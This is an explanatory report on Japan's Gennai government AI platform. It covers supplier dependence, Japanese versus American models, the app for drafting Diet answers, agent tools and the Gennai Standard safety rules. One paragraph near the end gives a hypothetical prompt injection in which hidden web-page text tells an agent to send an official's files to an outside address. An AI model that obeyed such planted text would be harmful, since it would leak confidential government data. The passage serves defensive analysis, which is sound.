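Gennai does better on replaceability, because its menu of models has already changed several times. An official who loses access to Claude can switch to Nova Lite in a few seconds, at some loss of quality. But both suppliers are American, so switching would help if Anthropic had a fault, but not if the US government imposed a ban.

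The developer of a Japanese model hosted on an American cloud can keep its own copy and restart the model elsewhere if the cloud company withdraws. Restarting could take days or many months, depending on whether anyone has prepared for it and can find enough suitable chips. American law can also require the cloud company to hand over data that it stores abroad.

A Japanese cloud removes that dependence but makes the government depend on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese service in Government Cloud. If it failed, the government would have to fall back on an American one. SAKURA's AI servers probably also use American-designed chips, which would keep working after an export ban, but adding more would be difficult. Even if a model in Japan kept working, officials could not reach it if Gennai's web interface or login system depended on a foreign cloud that had stopped.

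The main safeguard is therefore a tested fallback, which matters more than the nationality of the everyday model. Officials could use Claude daily at fairly low risk if the agency kept a capable Japanese model ready on a separate cloud and regularly rehearsed the switch. The agency would still be vulnerable if it ran only Japanese models without a fallback.

### The arguments about Japanese models

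Digital Minister Matsumoto argued at a press conference on 2 December 2025 that public trust and safe use require models that fit Japanese vocabulary and respect Japanese culture and values. He also argued that government use would support the development of trustworthy AI in Japan. The agency adds that officials' feedback would improve the models and that government purchases would give their developers steady demand.

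The argument from language is plausible for official documents, which have their own phrasing and conventions. The agency can test it, and eWeek is right that better accuracy in administrative work would be stronger evidence than preference scores. The argument from values is harder to assess. A model that reliably reproduces the government's position is useful for drafting a minister's reply, but less useful for finding the weak points in a policy. Under the Priority Plan, the agency is to check models for leanings towards particular values, and it should examine the Japanese models as closely as the American ones.

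The most obvious objection to the Japanese models is that they are weaker, and the evidence from 2026, though thin and mostly indirect, points that way. codenote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, a blog survey, reports that PLaMo 2.2 Prime, with 31 billion parameters, equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on a Japanese benchmark. That is impressive for its size, but it is only one benchmark, and the agency's contract is for the older PLaMo 2.0 Prime. The survey also reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a much larger Japanese model from March 2026, outperformed GPT-4o on Japanese benchmarks. But GPT-4o was almost two years old by then, and Rakuten's model is not among the five in the trial.

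The Liberal Democratic Party's white paper also implies a gap, since it asks the economy ministry to build a foundation for AI agents that matches the world's top models by 2027. The work is part of a project with a fiscal 2026 budget of 387.3 billion yen, almost 90 times the supplementary budget for the whole Government AI programme. The difference suggests that Gennai's purchases alone could do little to close the gap.

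A weaker model may still be good enough for many of Gennai's tasks, such as sorting public comments into categories or shortening an email. The difference in quality probably matters more for long reports and for the agent tools, where an early mistake can spoil every later step.

Cost is harder to judge because the companies supply their models free until March 2027. Small models need less computing for each answer, but a ministry or the agency may have to pay for dedicated servers even when few officials use the models. A fair comparison would use the prices the companies intend to charge from fiscal 2027, but the agency has not published those prices.

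Steady demand helps a company invest, but it reduces the pressure to improve if ministries will buy its model anyway. Officials can use other AI services instead, as many in the 2026 survey already did. A year of free supply favours large companies, and four of the five under contract are, or belong to, some of Japan's biggest technology groups. One of them, NTT Data, also develops Gennai's platform while the agency evaluates its model. There is no sign of unfair treatment, but the agency should make sure the company has no part in running or scoring the tests.

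### Running several models and choosing by task

In response to these objections, the government plans to keep both foreign and Japanese models. Under the Priority Plan, the agency is to run several models in Gennai during fiscal 2026, learn their strengths and weaknesses, and work out how to choose between them. In fiscal 2027 it is to develop a system that selects or combines models to suit each task, keeps costs down by accounting for each task's difficulty and urgency, and allows a switch to another model if a supplier fails or withdraws.

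This seems the right approach, and Gennai's two translation apps are already a simple version of it. But an app that works well with Claude may fail with another model given the same instructions, so the agency has to test each app with each model it might use, and again after every update. Choosing a model automatically is also difficult, because a question that looks easy may depend on an obscure exception in the law, and the cheapest model could get it wrong.

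The agency planned to open a call in November 2026 for the Japanese models it will buy for fiscal 2027, and then to run an evaluation test. It had also promised to publish a summary of the trial's results in the winter. As of early December, it does not appear to have opened the call or published any results.

The agency could reasonably pay more for a Japanese model to insure against losing access to foreign ones, or to support Japan's AI industry. Neither reason concerns the quality of the answers, so the agency should publish the extra cost separately. Otherwise ministries may have to pay for industrial policy out of their office budgets without knowing how much.

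## Parliamentary answers and AI agents in autumn 2026

In October 2026 the Digital Agency began using the models in Gennai for work harder than chat: drafting the answers that ministers and senior officials give in the Diet, and carrying out whole tasks as AI agents.

### Why Diet answers take until after midnight

Before a committee meets, its members tell the ministries what they intend to ask. Officials clarify the questions with each member, draft answers, agree on them with any other ministries affected, and get their superiors' approval, often overnight.

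The Cabinet's personnel bureau regularly surveys this work. Its 2026 survey covered 26 ministries and agencies from 27 February to 7 April, while the budget committees were sitting. On an average committee day, officials could not start on the last answers until 6:28 pm and finished at 1:27 am, according to 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026). The average finishing time was after midnight in all six surveys since 2022.

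Late notice from members is part of the explanation. In 1999 the parties agreed that the deadline for notice would, in principle, be noon two days before the meeting. But committees often scheduled meetings only the day before, so in 2014 the parties replaced the deadline with a promise to give notice promptly. This history comes from *「衆議院における『質問通告』の期限について」メモ* (2025), in which the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party (立憲民主党) defends its practice of giving notice for the budget committee by noon the day before.

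Most notices, however, are not very late. In 2026, only 101 of 1,585 arrived after 6 pm on the day before the meeting. In the previous year's survey, 内閣人事局's *令和７年国会対応業務に関する調査 結果* (2025), half of notices had arrived at least two days ahead. But one late or vague question can keep a team waiting after it has finished the others.

The work that follows took an average of six hours and 59 minutes in 2026. Officials have to search past answers, and according to the Digital Agency's *[Explanation of Government AI GENAI App] Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026), a keyword search often means trying one combination of words after another. They also check that the new answer fits earlier ones, the law and government policy, because an accidental change of wording can look like a change of policy. Then they prepare for follow-up questions.

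The survey results do not show how those seven hours divide between searching, writing and waiting for approval, so how much time an app could save is unclear. If officials spend most of the evening waiting for another ministry to approve the wording, a faster first draft will not get them home much earlier.

### One question, from notice to answer

NTT Docomo Business began developing the drafting app for the agency in April 2026. Gennai's earlier search app only finds and summarises past answers, while the new one covers most of the process. The following example is invented, including its figures and policies.

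At 4 pm a member notifies the education ministry that he will ask the minister the next day whether the government will pay for air conditioning in every school gymnasium that serves as an evacuation shelter. An official enters the question into the app, which breaks it into whether the state will pay, for which schools, and by when. The app also suggests points to clarify with the member, such as whether he means the full cost or a larger subsidy. The official still has to ask him, and to judge from his reply whether he wants a date or an admission from the minister that the present scheme is too slow.

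She then adds last year's answers, the subsidy rules and a set of prepared questions and answers to the app's document library. The app searches this material and finds a statement from last spring that 40% of the gymnasiums have air conditioning. She must check whether that figure is still current, because the app may miss a newer survey if nobody has uploaded it.

Before drafting, the official sets an "answer policy", which records who will speak, in which committee, and how much detail to give. The app then generates several drafts within minutes, according to *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026), a Jiji Press report. One draft describes the existing subsidy and promises continued support. Another promises to equip every shelter by 2030, which answers the question better but commits the government to spending that nobody has approved. The official and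 her superiors have to choose between them.

The app then predicts follow-up questions, perhaps about the total cost or why poorer towns have waited longest, and she decides which are likely enough to need an answer. This could lengthen her evening as easily as shorten it, because she may have to draft as many as ten more answers if the app lists ten plausible questions.

A contradiction check compares the draft with the reference material and past answers. Here it flags a conflict between the promised date of 2030 in the draft and the date of 2035 in last spring's answer. The official has to find out whether the policy has changed or the draft is wrong. Passing the check would be weak evidence that the answer is true, because a draft can agree with an outdated source.

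Finally, she exports the text to Word and negotiates it with the finance ministry and the officials responsible for disaster planning. The app does not handle these negotiations or the ministry's internal approval. She can add the final version to the library for the next person who gets a similar question.

### The trial

The agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries to evaluate the app during development. It also held a workshop from 14 to 16 July, where 39 junior officials from 15 ministries tried the prototype in three-hour sessions and discussed its layout and functions. About 80% of the evaluators who answered a survey after trying the app said they wanted to use it. However, the agency had found its evaluators through an open call, so they were probably keener than most officials, and the figure does not show whether the app saved them time.

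The prototype became available on Gennai on 30 October. The agency wanted officials to use it for real work during the extraordinary Diet session, which runs from 5 October to 12 December. It missed almost four weeks of the session, leaving about six for the trial. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have published any results. The full release is due in the ordinary session that starts in January 2027, so the agency will have only a few weeks between the sessions to fix the problems officials report.

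The personnel bureau's survey is an obvious but rough measure of the app's effect. Even without the app, the average time from the last possible start to the finish varied between six and a half and seven and a quarter hours from 2022 to 2026, so a half-hour drop in 2027 could be chance. Timing similar answers with and without the app, including the time spent checking them, would give the agency a better measure.

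### How much of an answer the model writes

The government presented the app mainly as a way to reduce overwork. In April 2026, Digital Minister Matsumoto Hisashi told the upper house Budget Committee that AI would help draft answers to reduce officials' workload and that he wanted to be among its first users, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*.

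In May, Umemura Mizuho of the Sanseito party asked in the upper house how much generative AI was helping officials work more efficiently. Matsumoto replied, "This answer was also drafted by Gennai," according to the Korean news site Digital Today, which cited a Japanese report. The agency had not yet released the drafting app, so his staff presumably used Gennai's chat and search apps or an early prototype.

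His remark shows that ministers already relied on Gennai for real answers, but not how much of those answers it wrote. "Drafted" could mean that the model wrote nearly everything, or that it produced an outline which officials then rewrote. Even an exact percentage would be of little use, because an official can change the whole policy by replacing one word, as in changing "will consider" to "will introduce". It would be more useful for the Diet to know whether an official had checked each factual claim against a source.

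A more serious worry is that the app will make answers more formulaic. Diet answers had that reputation long before AI. The app drafts from past answers, checks new drafts for contradictions with them and can store the results as material for later answers, all of which favours wording the government has used before. Some consistency is desirable, since a minister should not change policy by accident. But members often repeat a question because the last answer was evasive, and a second evasive answer would easily pass the contradiction check.

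The agency argues that faster searching gives officials more time to think about the substance of answers. That may happen if ministries set aside the time saved for this purpose. Officials may instead go home earlier, which would be good but would not make the answers more thoughtful.

The agency says that officials decide policy and settle the text, and that the minister answers for it. It warns that the app can invent facts and tells officials not to adopt a draft as it stands. This puts responsibility in the right place but does not ensure that anyone has time to check the draft, and an official working at midnight has a strong incentive to accept one that reads well.

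The app's "political judgment" mode also fits badly with the agency's position. Jiji describes the mode as adjusting the writing style to reflect political considerations, but how far a minister should go to satisfy a critic is more than a matter of style. Officials will need to treat its output with particular care.

### Agents, skills and three new tools

The drafting app follows a sequence that its developers fixed in advance. With an agent, the user describes the result she wants, and the model plans the steps, carries them out, then checks and corrects its work. The second AI Basic Plan defines agents roughly this way in the extracts from 内閣官房, the Cabinet Secretariat. The agency turned to agents because fixed apps work poorly for jobs that involve many files, web searches or an office's own criteria.

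A "skill" is a written work procedure, with its criteria and reference material, that an agent can follow and officials can share. An official who screens grant applications could record the order in which she checks documents, the grounds for rejection, the exceptions and the format of her report. She would describe the job in ordinary language, and the model would turn her description into a structured text file. Her successor could then have an agent follow the same procedure.

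This could be valuable in offices where only one person knows how a job works and is about to leave. A shared skill can also spread mistakes. If its author forgets an exception that she normally handles by instinct, every office that copies the skill may miss it too. Someone also has to update the skill when the law changes.

The agency has planned three tools around agents and skills, and only the first had clearly launched by early December:

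| Tool | What officials can do with it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Chat | Give one instruction for several tasks, including reading files and searching the web, and receive finished documents | Rolling out to ministries since 20 October |
| Gennai Kobo | Build small web apps in a personal development environment, run commands and visit any website, in chains of up to hundreds of steps | Due by about December 2026 |
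| Gennai Library | Share skills across ministries and download those of others | Planned for fiscal 2026 |

The date for the Library comes from AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026). The fullest account of the other two tools is 春夏冬's *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (2026). The agency likens Agent Chat to Claude Cowork and Gennai Kobo to Claude Code, both agent products from Anthropic. It believes, from its own research, that no other government has given such advanced tools to about 180,000 ordinary staff, although Kobo will be open only to officials who qualify.

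The agency organised a workshop for 17 November at which 34 officials from 27 organisations would each build a prototype agent for a problem from their work. Furukawa Toshiharu, who had succeeded Matsumoto as digital minister, called it the first of its kind in the government and described Gennai's agents as very useful and easy to use. About 20 technical advisers from 11 AI companies were to help, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026). With more than one adviser for every two officials, the workshop could produce good prototypes but could not test whether an official can build a reliable agent alone.

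### The Gennai Standard

An agent that can change files and visit websites can do more damage than a chatbot, and the government's general guideline had no detailed rules for agents. On 20 October the agency therefore published the Gennai Standard, which covers governance, security and safety. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which works on methods and criteria for evaluating AI safety, helped write it.

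The Standard divides responsibility among three groups. Users are the officials who work with Gennai. Administrators include each ministry's chief AI officer, its central management office for IT projects and its system managers. Developers are the Digital Agency staff who plan, build and run the platform.

Users must follow eleven basic principles, the first of which is to use AI actively and not avoid it excessively. Under other principles, officials may not copy AI output into administrative or official documents unless an official has checked it. They must verify important information in primary sources, such as laws and original publications, and check calculations by another method. They may not use unapproved AI services for convenience.

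Officials may use AI to look up an individual only when their duties require it, and may not reuse the results for another purpose. They also may not infer beliefs the person has not expressed, predict the person's behaviour or build a profile from several sources. These rules could complicate Diet work. Predicting follow-up questions from the topic seems harmless, but giving an agent a member's old speeches and asking what the member will do next would come close to breaking the rules, and might break them.

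Users are also partly responsible for controlling costs. Cloud companies charge for the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out, so officials can reduce costs by keeping instructions short, leaving out irrelevant documents and choosing a model no more powerful than the job needs. This matters more with agents, because a task with two hundred steps may call the model two hundred times.

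The following table matches the main risks with the safeguards in the Standard. The last column is an independent assessment.

| Risk | Main safeguards | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| False statements or wrong calculations | Check primary sources, recalculate, never copy unchecked output | Staff diligence |
| An early mistake spreads through later steps | Officials review, approve or stop the work at suitable stages | Staff diligence |
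| An agent deletes or overwrites files | Back up files, limit the task, check before and after | Staff diligence |
| Confidential data leaks through a website or contaminated software | Define the data and outside connections in advance, stop and report anything abnormal | Mostly staff diligence |
| Officials use AI to profile people | Limits on searches, inferences and stored information | Staff diligence |
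| Officials build faulty or insecure apps in Kobo | Literacy check, administrator's approval, testing before use | Administrators and staff diligence |
| Costs run out of control | Short prompts and suitable models, monitoring of use and spending | Staff diligence, with technical support |
| A bad change breaks Gennai, or someone alters its records | Separate environments for development and live use, approval of changes, minimal access rights, audit logs that nobody can alter | Technical controls and developers' procedures |

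The technical controls mostly protect the platform, and it is largely up to users to guard against bad answers and badly chosen commands. Audit logs help the agency find out what went wrong, but usually after the damage has occurred.

The entry conditions reflect the difference in risk between the tools. Officials can use Agent Chat after agreeing to a pop-up notice, which many will accept without reading. For Kobo, they must reach a set level in a literacy check or similar test, and an administrator must confirm that they may use it. These requirements are a much better barrier, although passing a test once does not ensure that an official will be careful when busy.

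In its August slides, デジタル庁 promotes "vibe coding", in which officials without specialist knowledge describe an app and the model writes it. But in the same slides it urges officials to have the courage not to hand to AI any skills that they do not understand or possess themselves, and the Standard tells Kobo users not to run any process they cannot understand. Few generalist officials can read program code, so the rule, taken literally, would stop many of them from using Kobo for its main purpose. In practice, they will probably judge an app by whether its results look right.

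Under the Standard, users are supposed to guard against prompt injection, but diligence alone can achieve little. Suppose an official's agent visits forty websites to compare foreign subsidy schemes, and one page contains hidden text instructing AI systems to send their files to an outside address. The agent may obey. The official never sees the page, so telling her to be vigilant does not help much. Restricting what the agent can open and where it can send data would protect her better, though it would also remove some of the freedom that makes Kobo useful.

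Software could also enforce some of the human checks. 春夏冬 notes that the government is considering rules for agents in its general guideline, including a proposal that an official confirm irreversible actions, such as sending money. If Gennai automatically paused to request confirmation before such actions, the check would work even if the official had never read the Standard, provided that the requests were rare enough for officials to keep reading them.
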